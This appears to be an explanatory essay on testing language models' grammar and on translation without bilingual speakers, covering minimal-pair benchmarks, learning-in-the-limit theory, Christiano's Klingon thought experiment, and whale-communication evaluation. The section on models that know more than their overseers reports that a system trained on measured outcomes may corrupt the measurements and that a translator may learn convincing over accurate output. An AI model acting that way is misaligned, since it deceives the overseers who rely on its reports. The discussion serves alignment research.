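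### How a model passes

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. For example, after "The cats", a model might give "annoy" a probability of 0.0004 and "annoys" 0.0001, then give "Tim" 0.002 after either verb. "The cats" contributes the same factor to both sentences, so the correct sentence, "The cats annoy Tim", is four times as probable as "The cats annoys Tim", and the model passes the test.

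A model that guesses will get about half the pairs right. On a set of 100 pairs it will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score of 58% is weak evidence that it has learned any grammar. A model can also beat 50% by favoring common words. One that has learned only that "is" is more frequent than "are" will pass every pair with a singular subject and fail every pair with a plural one. If 80 of the 100 pairs have singular subjects, it will score 80% without having learned anything about agreement.

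The end of the sentence can also hide a mistake. Suppose that after "The cats", a model gives "is" a probability of 0.03 and "are" 0.02, so it rates the wrong verb as more likely. But "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous", so the model gives "numerous" a probability of 0.001 after "are" and 0.0001 after "is". "The cats are numerous" is then nearly seven times as probable as "The cats is numerous", and the model passes the test.

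### BLiMP

The "numerous" example comes from *BLiMP*, in which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) turned earlier tests of English verb agreement into a broad test of English grammar. They wrote templates for 67 kinds of contrast, and a program filled each template with words to make 1,000 pairs. The sentences in a pair are the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, which limits the effects of length and word frequency.

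Individual English speakers chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 81.5%. A 5-gram model, which uses counts of word sequences to predict each word from the four before it, scored 61.2%, so local word counts aren't enough for most pairs. GPT-2 was good at agreement in simple sentences but did 22 points worse when another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake".

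A model can pass one set of pairs without having learned the general rule. English allows "She knows what he bought" but neither "She knows what he bought the car" nor "She knows that he bought". The models that Warstadt and colleagues tested mostly rejected sentences with the first mistake but failed to reject those with the second, although both break the same rule about when an object can be missing.

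*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had admitted that some sentences were odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that the oddness affects both members of a pair equally. Their argument addresses the implausibility but not the lack of variety.

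### Pairs for 101 languages

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, made 128,321 pairs in 101 languages without writing templates. They used Universal Dependencies, a collection of real texts in which annotators have marked the grammatical role of each word, and UniMorph, a database of word forms. Their program works in four steps:

1. It finds sentences in which a noun is the subject of a verb that might agree with it in number, person or gender.
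2. It checks how often such nouns and verbs do agree in that language. In Dutch, 98.9% of plural subjects before the verb have a plural verb. In Turkish only 16.1% do, because a plural subject can take a singular verb. Changing *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar* ("The boys are walking") to *Oğlanlar yürüyor* produces another correct sentence, so the program makes no such pairs.
3. It replaces the verb with a form that doesn't agree.
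4. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement, chosen to balance common and rare words and easy and hard sentences.

The check in step 2 is weak for languages with few annotated texts. The program drops a type of agreement only if the rate is clearly below 90%, and keeps it if there is too little data to tell. In 14 of the 101 languages, no type of agreement passed the check with statistical confidence, so some of their pairs may contain two correct sentences. Jumelet and colleagues could do only spot checks by hand.

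Universal Dependencies covered about 168 languages, which leaves out most of the world's languages. Others, including Indonesian with its some 200 million speakers, can't be tested on agreement because their verbs don't agree with their subjects. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn to translate during training, found no suitable set of minimal pairs for Indonesian. Testing rarer constructions requires even more text. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested words like "anymore", which is fine in "She does not drink milk anymore" but not in "She drinks milk anymore". It required at least 100,000 annotated words per language, with an exception for Hungarian, and included 33 languages. Indonesian had six pairs, and a model guessing at random would get all six right one time in 64.

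The table shows average accuracy on MultiBLiMP for two of the best models in 2025, with languages grouped by each language's share of the web.

| Model | Rarest 60% of languages | Next 30% | Most common 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3, chat version | 73.1 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 85.8 |

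The chat version does worse, so training a model to follow instructions seems to weaken its grammar, or at least distort its probabilities. Models also tended to fail when they split the correct verb into more pieces than the wrong one, so these failures are partly due to how models divide text.

Jumelet and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a family of tiny models that each learned one language from at most a gigabyte of text. They did significantly better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama in 39 of 70 languages and significantly worse in only seven. Simple word patterns may explain some high scores, at least on other tests. A 5-gram model scored 89.5% on Güven and colleagues' Finnish pairs, higher than some models with billions of parameters.

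### Probabilities or answers

Companies usually don't provide the probabilities of closed models, so many evaluators ask the model which sentence is correct. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with measuring probabilities directly on six models from OpenAI and Google. To test agreement directly, a researcher compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". To test it with a prompt, the researcher quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next. If a model could report its own probabilities accurately, both methods would give the same result.

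Hu and Levy found that measuring a model's probabilities directly generally gave results as good as prompting it or better, and that the two methods agreed less the further the prompt's question was from predicting the next word. They conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge, because the model may have failed at the extra task of judging a sentence. They compare this to the distinction between competence and performance.

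But probabilities also depend on what people tend to talk about. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the example of "The moons emerge", which is correct but which people on Earth rarely need to say. A model might therefore assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Comparing "The moons emerge" with "The moons emerges" avoids this problem, because both express the same message.

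The advantage of probabilities seems to disappear in larger models, where prompts did better in a 2025 study by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald that Jumelet and colleagues cite. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that we should expect this if judging sentences is a separate task that is hard for small models. It also discusses the 2025 study's other claim, that models don't use their own probabilities when they answer. If so, a model may answer correctly using different knowledge from what it uses to write. An evaluator would then learn little from the answers about whether the model will write correctly, but the answers would still matter most if the evaluator wants a grammar checker.

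Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, used both methods on 1,444 Ukrainian pairs and 19 openly available models. Reference works decided which sentence was correct. These are some of the average scores:

| What the pairs test | Probability | Probability, adjusted for length | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb | 95.1% | 88.6% | 83.8% |
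| Number and noun | 84.5% | 83.9% | 75.6% |
| Phrases copied from Russian | 77.3% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Vocative | 15.3% | 32.3% | 32.5% |

The prompts were less reliable than the table suggests. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked each question twice, with the sentences in both orders. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, so they nearly always answered by position. One model had the third-highest score with prompts, although it was consistent on fewer than one pair in five.

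The vocative is the form for addressing someone. In standard Ukrainian, a man called Oleh is addressed as *Olezhe*, but most models preferred plain *Oleh*. The plain form is shorter and probably more common overall, so this could be the word-frequency problem again. But a version of Gemma trained further on Ukrainian scored 95% after the adjustment for length, so the method doesn't force a low score. The other models may have learned from people who write *Oleh* even when addressing someone, in which case the test marks them wrong for following how some people use Ukrainian rather than the standard.

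Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using a model's internal numbers. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may represent grammaticality separately from probability. However, a probe might only detect which sentences are probable. To check this, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes training the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probe had relied on probability, it should then do no better than chance on new sentences.

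### M-GATE: separate scores for grammar and translation

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on both grammar and translation. It tested grammar with prompts because that is how people use these models, and because comparing probabilities can be misleading in languages other than English. Three linguists for each of 30 languages wrote sentences meant to fool language models, half with an error and half without. One Finnish example uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the standard *Thaimaahan*. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five test models misjudged it and the other two linguists accepted it as valid. *M-GATE* kept the hardest 100 sentences per language and left out languages without a settled standard, such as Kurdish.

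The model sees one sentence at a time and says whether it contains a mistake. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of incorrect sentences the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of correct sentences it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 0. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged an average of 78% of the incorrect sentences and 42% of the correct ones. In a set with 50 of each, TP is 39 and FP is 21, so the score is (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40), or about 0.37.

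Gemini's actual average, 0.36, was the best of any model, and the median model scored −0.02. The scores are low largely because of the choice of sentences. On mistakes that the linguists had not selected for difficulty, the models that Burkert and colleagues rechecked scored between 0.68 and 0.94.

The grammar scores can't be compared between languages, because each language has its own 100 sentences, which may not be equally hard. Nearly all models scored at or below chance on the Polish and Japanese sentences, while most scored above chance on the Kinyarwanda ones. This doesn't show that the models know Kinyarwanda better than Japanese, because the Kinyarwanda linguists may just have found it harder to write sentences that models get wrong.

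The translation scores are comparable across languages because every language starts from the same 100 English sentences. A model translates each sentence into the language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three language models compare the two English versions on a scale from 1 to 5, which Burkert and colleagues convert to a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder half of the sentences, the trend for the ten lowest-resource languages rises from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. A score of 0.51 is about 3 on the original scale, where the core of the meaning survives but something important is lost or changed. A score of 0.74 is about 4, where only minor details are lost. Scores for high-resource languages, which had less room to improve, rose from 0.82 to 0.85.

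The rise is across different models, so it doesn't show how any one model developed. The judges also never see the text in the other language, so a model could get full marks if it wrote Spanish when asked for Guarani and then translated the Spanish back correctly.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Across models, the correlation between grammar and translation scores was only 0.56. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were among the best translators but did badly on grammar. This can happen because a translator can ignore a wrong ending if the meaning is clear. Many of the errors in M-GATE are also ones that native speakers make, and a Finn who writes *Thaimaaseen* still knows Finnish. A model that translates well but fails this grammar test may lack only a proofreader's command of the written standard.

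The Goldfish models are a clearer case of grammar without translation. They usually choose the right verb form, but each has learned only one language, so it has nothing to translate into. A high score on minimal pairs also doesn't show that such a model has learned what the sentences mean. It could have learned which noun endings go with which verb endings without connecting either to the number of boys.

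An evaluator could test both kinds of knowledge at once by asking a model to translate pairs of correct sentences whose meanings differ because of one ending. For example, one Turkish sentence could use *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") and the other *evlerimizden* ("from our houses"). If the rest of the sentence fits both words, the model has to use the ending to translate each sentence correctly.

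### Learning a language in the limit

Theorists have given exact definitions of learning a language, though for an idealised learner. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the best-known one, which Mark Gold proposed in 1967. In this definition, a language is a set of strings, and the learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one and presents its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language the adversary picked. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is correct. It never sees a string labelled as incorrect, and nobody tells it whether a guess was right.

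Gold proved that no learner can do this for some simple classes of languages. A class that uses whole numbers in place of sentences shows why. One candidate language contains all whole numbers, including the negative ones. Each of the others contains a smallest number and every whole number above it, such as "0 and up", "−1 and up" and "−2 and up".

The adversary presents 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "0 and up", since otherwise it would fail if that were the language. The adversary then presents −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", as it must for the same reason. Then comes −2, and so on. If this continues forever, every whole number appears, so the language was "all whole numbers", but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

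A learner that also saw labelled mistakes would succeed. It could guess "all whole numbers" until it saw, say, −6 labelled as wrong, and then wait to find the smallest number allowed. A learner that sees only correct examples can never tell whether −6 is impossible or just hasn't come up yet.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that, after each example, the learner has to produce a new string instead of naming the language. The learner generates in the limit if, from some point on, every string it produces is in the language and hasn't already appeared. This is easy in the number example because the learner can produce a number larger than any it has seen, which is in the language no matter which candidate is correct.

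They proved that some learner can do this for any list of infinite languages, as long as it can check whether a given string is in a given candidate. Using the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples so far doesn't always work, because that candidate may be too large. If "all integers" comes first and the language is "0 and up", no example will rule out the first candidate, and the learner may keep producing negative numbers.

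Their learner looks for a candidate that contains all the examples so far and lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. The true language eventually meets this condition, because only finitely many candidates come before it, and any of those that doesn't contain the whole true language will eventually fail to contain an example. At each step, the learner considers more of the list and uses the last candidate that meets the condition. Once the learner has reached the true language and it meets the condition, any later candidate that also does must lie inside it, so everything the learner produces is correct.

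The learner may use only a small part of the language. In the number example, it could produce ever larger numbers and never a negative one. If it also had to cover the whole language, it would need to know whether −6 belongs, and it would face Gold's problem again. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this conflict between producing only correct strings and covering the language. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a program that must decide whether a generator produces strings outside the language. With correct examples alone, this is as hard as identification, but labelled mistakes make it possible. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies learners that can't remember every example.

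Neither definition gives an evaluator a test to run on a model. Both require the model to be right forever after some point, and a model that has produced a million correct sentences could still get the next one wrong. No fixed number of examples is always enough to identify a language, even when there are only two candidates. If one language contains all strings and the other contains only strings of even length, any number of even-length strings fits both.

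Generation is better in this respect. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a fixed number of examples is enough if the list of candidates is finite. For infinite lists, *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) shows that the number need not depend on the order of the examples. But it still depends on which language the adversary picked, so someone who didn't already know the language couldn't calculate it.

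We also have no list of candidate languages that is certain to include Ukrainian, and no program that decides which sentences are Ukrainian. Speakers have to decide, and they may disagree about *Oleh* and *Olezhe*. Even if they agreed on every sentence, a model could satisfy the definition of generation by writing "I have one goat", "I have two goats", "I have three goats" and so on forever, without being able to say anything else.

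## Klingon and whales: translation with no bilingual speaker

Every translation test so far depended on someone who knew both languages. Meta's references in Jinghpaw were bad, but a Jinghpaw speaker could find the mistakes. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, imagines a case with no such person. We have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, which he treats as the language of real aliens, but no parallel text, and nobody speaks both. We train a language model on all of it until it is fluent in each language. The model seems to know enough to translate, and the problem is how to train it to translate as well as it can.

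Christiano would accept an explanation in place of a neat English sentence, for example that a Klingon word means a small animal, perhaps a bit like a frog, with a note that the meaning is uncertain. He doubts that existing methods of unsupervised translation, which learn without parallel text, would give such answers or use everything the model has learned.

A model could plausibly translate a language that has no bilingual speakers, since the larger of Google's test models translated major European languages nearly as well when trained without the translations researchers had found in its data. But the researchers knew this only because they could score its output against reference translations.

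### Feedback, debate and a helper

Developers often improve a model with human feedback. People compare two of its outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Here, the person comparing two English explanations of a Klingon sentence would know no Klingon, and could only pick the one that sounds better.

Another method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person judges who won. Suppose one says that *qapla* means "great success" and the other says "minor success". A debate works best if the debaters can reduce their disagreement to a small question that the judge can check, and Christiano sees no easy way to do that here. The evidence is spread over many passages. If each one favours "great" by odds of only 1.05 to 1, 100 independent passages together favour it by about 130 to 1, but a judge who reads three of them learns almost nothing.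 The debaters would also have to agree on the meanings of the other words in each passage, which may be just as hard to settle. And a model may be unable to cite the passages, just as a Spanish speaker can't list the conversations from which they learned a word.

Christiano's own proposal, which he calls a "vague hope", has four steps:

1. While the main model trains on Klingon, developers also train a helper model that explains in English what Klingon phrases mean.
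2. They show a person part of a Klingon text and ask which word comes next. The person can consult the helper.
3. They adjust the helper to make the person's predictions more accurate.
4. The person uses the trained helper to judge proposed translations, and those judgments train the translator.

The idea is that a person who understands a text should predict it better, so the training should reward explanations that help people understand. But a person can predict well with a bad explanation. One commenter imagined a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could give the person that word or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and the prediction would be right either way. Another commenter replied that false meanings would often lead to wrong predictions, but wasn't sure this would correct the helper enough.

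Christiano had already admitted a gap of this kind. The four steps allow the helper to be a second copy of the Klingon model that tells people what to write. To prevent this, developers need a prior, here a ranking of possible helpers by how believable they are before seeing any data. He knew of no credible way to write one down for complex programs. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which explains the general method behind the helper, also describes that method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

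A third commenter suggested a debate in which each side writes a whole English–Klingon dictionary. The judge picks a random Klingon passage and decides which dictionary helps more in understanding it. This tests each dictionary as a whole, so the debate isn't about *qapla* alone. Christiano replied that the dictionary does basically the same job as his helper, with three differences. Running many such debates would take too many resources, so the dictionary should be learned and tested while the main model trains. A static dictionary leaves out most of what a translator knows, so a model that answers questions would be better. And the best measure of helpfulness is probably whether the person predicts the next word correctly. With those changes, the dictionary becomes his own proposal. He conceded that he had been a little too pessimistic about translation, since a crude prior that the helper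 should mostly explain what terms mean might work passably.

The same commenter suggested having the model complete a sentence such as "The researchers analyzed the Klingon phrase and concluded it roughly means". Christiano answered that the model's completion would at best predict what human researchers would conclude, which could be less than the model has learned.

### A model that knows more than its overseers

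Klingon illustrates a more general problem. A language model learns intuitions from huge amounts of data, and often nobody can trace them to reasons that a person could check. Most of what models had learned by 2020 came from some human, so a developer could in principle hire somebody who knew it too. Christiano expected later models to learn things on their own, for example by writing code and seeing what works, and then there would be no such person to hire.

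Christiano gives the example of a model with an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money. Users who ignore it may lose out to competitors who don't, but those who follow it can check the model only by what happens afterwards. He thinks this is dangerous because a system trained on measured results tends to pursue whatever is measured, including by corrupting the measurements. For the same reason, a translator trained to please people who know no Klingon would learn to write convincing English.

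One response is to train a model to explain itself honestly in languages that people can check, and hope that it does the same in Klingon. Researchers could test this with Welsh by removing every Welsh–English translation they can find from the training data, training the model, and asking Welsh speakers to grade its output. Success would be encouraging, but Welsh and English speakers live in much the same world, so a method that works for them might fail for aliens.

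### When translation is possible without parallel text

The closest real counterpart to translating Klingon is the effort to translate whale communication. Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, studies sperm whales, which exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. Four of its researchers asked under what conditions a program could learn to translate such a language from recordings alone (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*).

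"A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" defines the correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid fluent in both English and whale would give. Where English has no words for something, she might say "(something about echolocation)". A translator's error is the share of whale texts that it translates differently from the mermaid. This assumes that each text has one correct translation, which Quine doubted.

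The theory also assumes that the mermaid's way of translating is among those the program can consider, and that no two whale texts get the same translation, though an appendix relaxes the second condition. The program also has a prior, which measures how plausible each English text is as a translation from whale. A language model with some facts about whales could supply this prior. GPT-3, for example, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as probable as the same sentence with "father" in place of "mother". The program tries different translators and keeps the one whose outputs are the most plausible overall.

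For example, suppose we know from the English texts that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat mysids (small crustaceans). The Welsh texts are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* occurs in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind in the English texts, so *siarc* is "shark". Then *eog*, which the shark eats, must be "salmon", and *bennog* must be "herring". This is nearly right, but *bwytaodd* means "ate".

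Goldwasser and colleagues turn the example into a model with random facts of this kind. They prove that, with at least 99% probability, the chosen translator's error is at most a constant times

log n / (α² d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things mentioned in the English texts; r is how many of those are mentioned in the source language; d is the average number of facts about each thing; and m is the number of source sentences collected. The agreement α between the two sets of facts is 1 if they match completely and close to 0 if they are almost unrelated.

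Collecting four times as many sentences halves the second term but doesn't change the first, which comes from ambiguity. If Welsh speakers only ever said *bwytaodd siarc eog*, we couldn't tell whether it was about sharks and salmon or salmon and herring, however often we heard it. More facts about each animal would help us tell, which is why a more complex language is easier to translate. If α halves, d must quadruple to keep the first term the same.

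A second model assumes no grammar at all. Some texts are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and a wrong translator will sooner or later produce one. Suppose a translator gets 10% of texts wrong, and each wrong translation has a 10% chance of being nonsense. Each new text then has a 1% chance of exposing it, and its chance of surviving 1,000 different texts is about 1 in 23,000. But the program has to rule out many bad translators at once. If describing a translator takes 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and ruling out all those that are wrong at least 10% of the time takes about 70,000 different texts. In general, the error is at most a constant times

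ln |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

where |Θ| is the number of possible translators, α is now the share of texts that are nonsense, and |T| is the number of different texts in the source language. Hearing the same text again doesn't help, so a species with only 5,000 different things to say could never supply 70,000 tests.

A real translation system is much larger than 1,000 bits. For a system with 5 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the same calculation gives a bound of more than 5 trillion texts, far more than anyone has recorded from whales. Such bounds usually greatly overestimate how much data neural networks need, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but doesn't reliably estimate the number of texts. The paper's experiments also used only invented data, with at most 10 things to talk about in the first model.

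The prior is a more serious weakness, as it was for Christiano. A language model's estimate of what a whale would plausibly say comes from what people have written about whales. If whales often say things that people would find bizarre, the program will penalize the correct translation.

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) tests unsupervised translation on languages that pairs of AI agents developed themselves. One agent saw a picture and sent a message of six symbols, and the other had to pick that picture out of ten. A translation system then learned from the messages and, separately, from English captions of the same kind of picture. Its translations scored between 6 and 9 on BLEU, using the best match among five captions of the picture, while translations of messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. The system usually got the main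 object right and the details wrong.

Those results only partly support the theory. The best translations came from the game with pictures from many categories, where the agents had a wide range of things to distinguish. But the game with the least predictable messages had the worst translations, so greater variety in the signals didn't help. The captions also described the kind of thing the agents were communicating about, and nobody has a matching collection of English texts for whales.

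### Shuffling the translation

If a program translated whale codas into English, someone would still have to check whether the translations were any good. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes ShufflEval, a metric that needs no reference translations. The program translates each turn of a conversation without access to the others, and a language model then judges whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order or shuffled.

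If a conversation has k turns, there are k! − 1 ways to shuffle them. For each shuffled order π, ρ is 1 if the judge prefers it to the original and 0 if not. The loss of a translation T with turns t₁ to tₖ is the average:

loss(T) = 1/(k! − 1) × Σ ρ(t₁…tₖ, t_π(1)…t_π(k))

In the first three turns of an invented whale conversation from the paper, a calf asks its mother to go for a dive soon, she answers that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the calf says it was fifty. These turns can be shuffled into 3! − 1 = 5 other orders. Most of them put an answer before the remark it answers, but in one plausible order the mother speaks first, and the calf then corrects her and asks to dive. If the judge prefers that order to the original and rejects the other four, the loss is 1/5, or 0.2, and the ShufflEval score is 0.8. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

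Translating turn by turn matters because a language model that sees a whole document can invent a coherent translation. Paradise and colleagues gave models a whole Wikipedia article in Santali, a language of eastern India, about a disused railway line in Patna. GPT-3.5 produced an essay on wild animals, and GPT-4 wrote about a religious text. When asked to translate one paragraph at a time, GPT-3.5 wrote about forest fires, a revolt against the British, a thirsty crow and a tiger. These paragraphs were unrelated, so no order made more sense than another.

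Scoring the English alone doesn't catch invented content. When a language model rated whole-article translations without a reference, more than 94% of those by GPT-5 and by the weaker GPT-4o-mini got at least 90 out of 100, and GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-5. Many of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated translations scored 0 when compared with the English articles.

### How well the shuffle test agreed with references

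Paradise and colleagues tested ShufflEval on 15 of OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. The models translated the first six paragraphs of 100 Wikipedia articles, ten from each of ten low-resource languages. GPT-5 then compared the original paragraph order of each translation with ten random shuffles, twice each, with the two options swapped the second time. It recognised the original order of English articles 96% of the time, which suggests it was a good judge. GPT-4 separately scored each translation against the English version of the article.

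They then repeated the test with ten languages that GPT-5 had invented for alien species. One species converses through beams of neutrinos, and another splits into dozens of stones that share a mind. The translators received a long description of the language and its speakers, and translated sentence by sentence. The table shows the correlation between ShufflEval and the reference-based scores.

| Scores compared | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
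|---|---|---|
| Average for each model | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Single articles | 0.54 | – |

The figure for single articles is lower partly because ten shuffles give a noisy score. If a translation's true score is 0.7, the score from ten independent shuffles has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The English articles were also not direct translations of the others. An evaluator would need many conversations to score one translator.

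The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks because the systems differed widely in quality, as they did in BLEU's first test. In the experiment with invented languages, GPT-5 created the languages, wrote the texts and their reference translations, judged the shuffles, and was one of the translators. No human speaker took part in either experiment. The results do show that the test can distinguish a translator that understands the source from one that makes things up, which is its main purpose.

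A low score is harder to interpret. In another invented example, cows call "I'm here. Where are you?" four times, and one cow says "I'm hungry". There are 119 ways to shuffle the five turns, and 23 of them leave the text unchanged. The rest only change where "I'm hungry" appears. A perfect translator would score about 0.5, the same as one that wrote random sentences, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the translator was bad or the language was simple.

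### A wrong translation that passes

Paradise and colleagues argue that pure invention can't score above 0.5, which is right as long as each turn is translated separately. A translation unrelated to the turn can't contain any trace of where the turn came in the conversation. But a translator can use something in the turn and still get the meaning wrong. Paradise and colleagues give the example of texts whose segments begin with rising numbers, where a translator that rendered only the numbers would get a perfect score. They reply that anyone who looked at the output would notice.

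A consistent mistake would be much harder to notice. Suppose a translator always writes "aunt" for "mother", "hunt" for "dive" and "heartbeats" for "breaths". The calf asks its aunt to go hunting soon, she answers that they surfaced only ten heartbeats ago, and the calf says it was fifty. Every turn is wrong, but the order makes as much sense as before, so the score is the same. ShufflEval tests how the turns relate to each other, and a consistent substitution can keep those relations while changing what the conversation is about.

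The GPT-5 translation of the railway article contains a possible example. In the translation, passenger trains start in 1974, while in the English article they stop that year. One of the two articles may be wrong, but if the mistake is GPT-5's, shuffling the paragraphs wouldn't reveal it, because the dates are in order either way.

According to the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues, if a language is rich enough, mistranslating "dive" as "hunt" should eventually produce nonsense, such as a whale hunting to escape a storm at the surface. An evaluator could therefore combine the shuffle test with a test of plausibility over many conversations, though this wouldn't catch a substitution that never produces nonsense.

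A translator could also pass by using features of the recording instead of the meaning of the calls. If calls get louder as a whale swims towards the microphone, a translator that turned loudness into "I am far away", "I am closer" and "I am here" would produce a well-ordered story, even though the whale may not have been saying where it was.

### Do the animals have to answer?

In *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023), Tel Aviv University neurobiologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi argue that anything an AI system infers about context without supervision must be validated by controlled experiments that measure how animals respond. They warn that such systems use any available information and so tend to find spurious correlations, as with loudness.

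Their challenge, named after Doctor Dolittle, has three conditions, according to ScienceAlert. The system must use the animal's own signals rather than teach it new ones. It must do so in several contexts, not only in courtship or danger. The animal must also respond measurably, as if to another of its kind. A robotic honeybee that dances to send other bees to a particular place meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because the dance communicates only where to go.

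This tests the ability to talk to animals, so a good whale-to-English translator could fail it because it can't produce codas. But testing a translator also requires a response from the animals. The usual method is playback, in which researchers play recorded calls to animals. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences*, a review of research on crows and their relatives, describes how researchers first note what is happening when animals make a call, or how others react, and then play the call when nothing of the kind is happening. If ravens gather to mob a predator when none is present, they must have learned something from the call itself.

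If whales that hear the calf's request start a dive, playback could expose the translator that confuses hunting with diving. But a failure to respond would prove little, because a whale can understand a request and refuse it, as the mother does in the invented conversation. *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* makes the related criticism that playback works well for signals that cause immediate reactions, such as alarms, and so narrows the kinds of meaning that researchers look for.

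An animal's response can also be ambiguous. Yovel's laboratory has generated bat calls that no bat ever made. In Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize*, Yovel says that if a bat moves an ear on hearing one, nobody knows whether it recognised a greeting or just a sound, and that a brain scan wouldn't settle it. Biologists also disagree about how to run experiments that play sounds to animals. *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence*, a study of an exchange with a humpback whale in Alaska, lists arguments over controls, the choice of recordings and what counts as an appropriate response.

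Paradise and colleagues object to playback mainly because it can harm animals. Male sperm whales that heard recorded killer whales broke off their foraging dives, and song sparrows exposed to the sounds of predators for a long time raised about 40% fewer young. They also argue that recordings are better value. Their proof assumes that each playback experiment is as informative as possible, revealing one bit of the best translator's description, and calls this the "whalebreak" model. If an observation costs a fraction ε of an experiment, and the observers spend 1/c of the experimenters' budget, then with 99% probability the observers' loss is higher by at most

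√(εc × (3b/2 + 10/n))

where n is the number of experiments and b is the number of bits each one reveals. Suppose an experiment costs as much as 2,400 recordings, and the observers have a quarter of the budget. They can then afford 600 recordings for every experiment, and with b at 1 and a large n, their loss is at most about 0.05 higher.

Yovel and Rechavi asked a different question. The proof compares two ways of finding a translator that scores low on a given loss. If the loss is ShufflEval's, the observers are guaranteed a translator that passes the shuffle test nearly as often as one found by experiment, but it may be the one that translates "dive" as "hunt". The paper itself says experiments could be especially useful for questions about what would happen in other circumstances.

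Observation can do more than the shuffle test, however, because the theory allows the loss to include facts such as where the animals were, the water temperature and when they fed. If tags show that whales usually dive soon after a certain exchange and seldom feed on those dives, "dive" is a better translation than "hunt", and researchers can learn this without playing calls to the whales. Playback is needed when a call and a situation always occur together, because recordings then can't show which of them the other whales are reacting to. It would be sensible to use recordings to eliminate most candidates and save playback for the rest. Three experiments could in principle reduce eight surviving translators to one, if each gave a clear answer that ruled out half of those remaining.

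### Dolphins and sperm whales in 2026

The challenge now has an annual award, the Coller-Dolittle Prize. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes the project that won the 2025 prize, led by Laela Sayigh of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Sayigh's team has recorded the dolphins of Sarasota Bay in Florida for decades and identified more than 250 signature whistles, which work rather like names. About half of the whistles that free-swimming dolphins make are not signature whistles. Among these, the team found 20 types that several dolphins share, and has played recordings of them underwater while filming the reactions with drones. The researchers know which dolphins live in the bay and what they usually do, so they have far more evidence to work with than a translator's English output.

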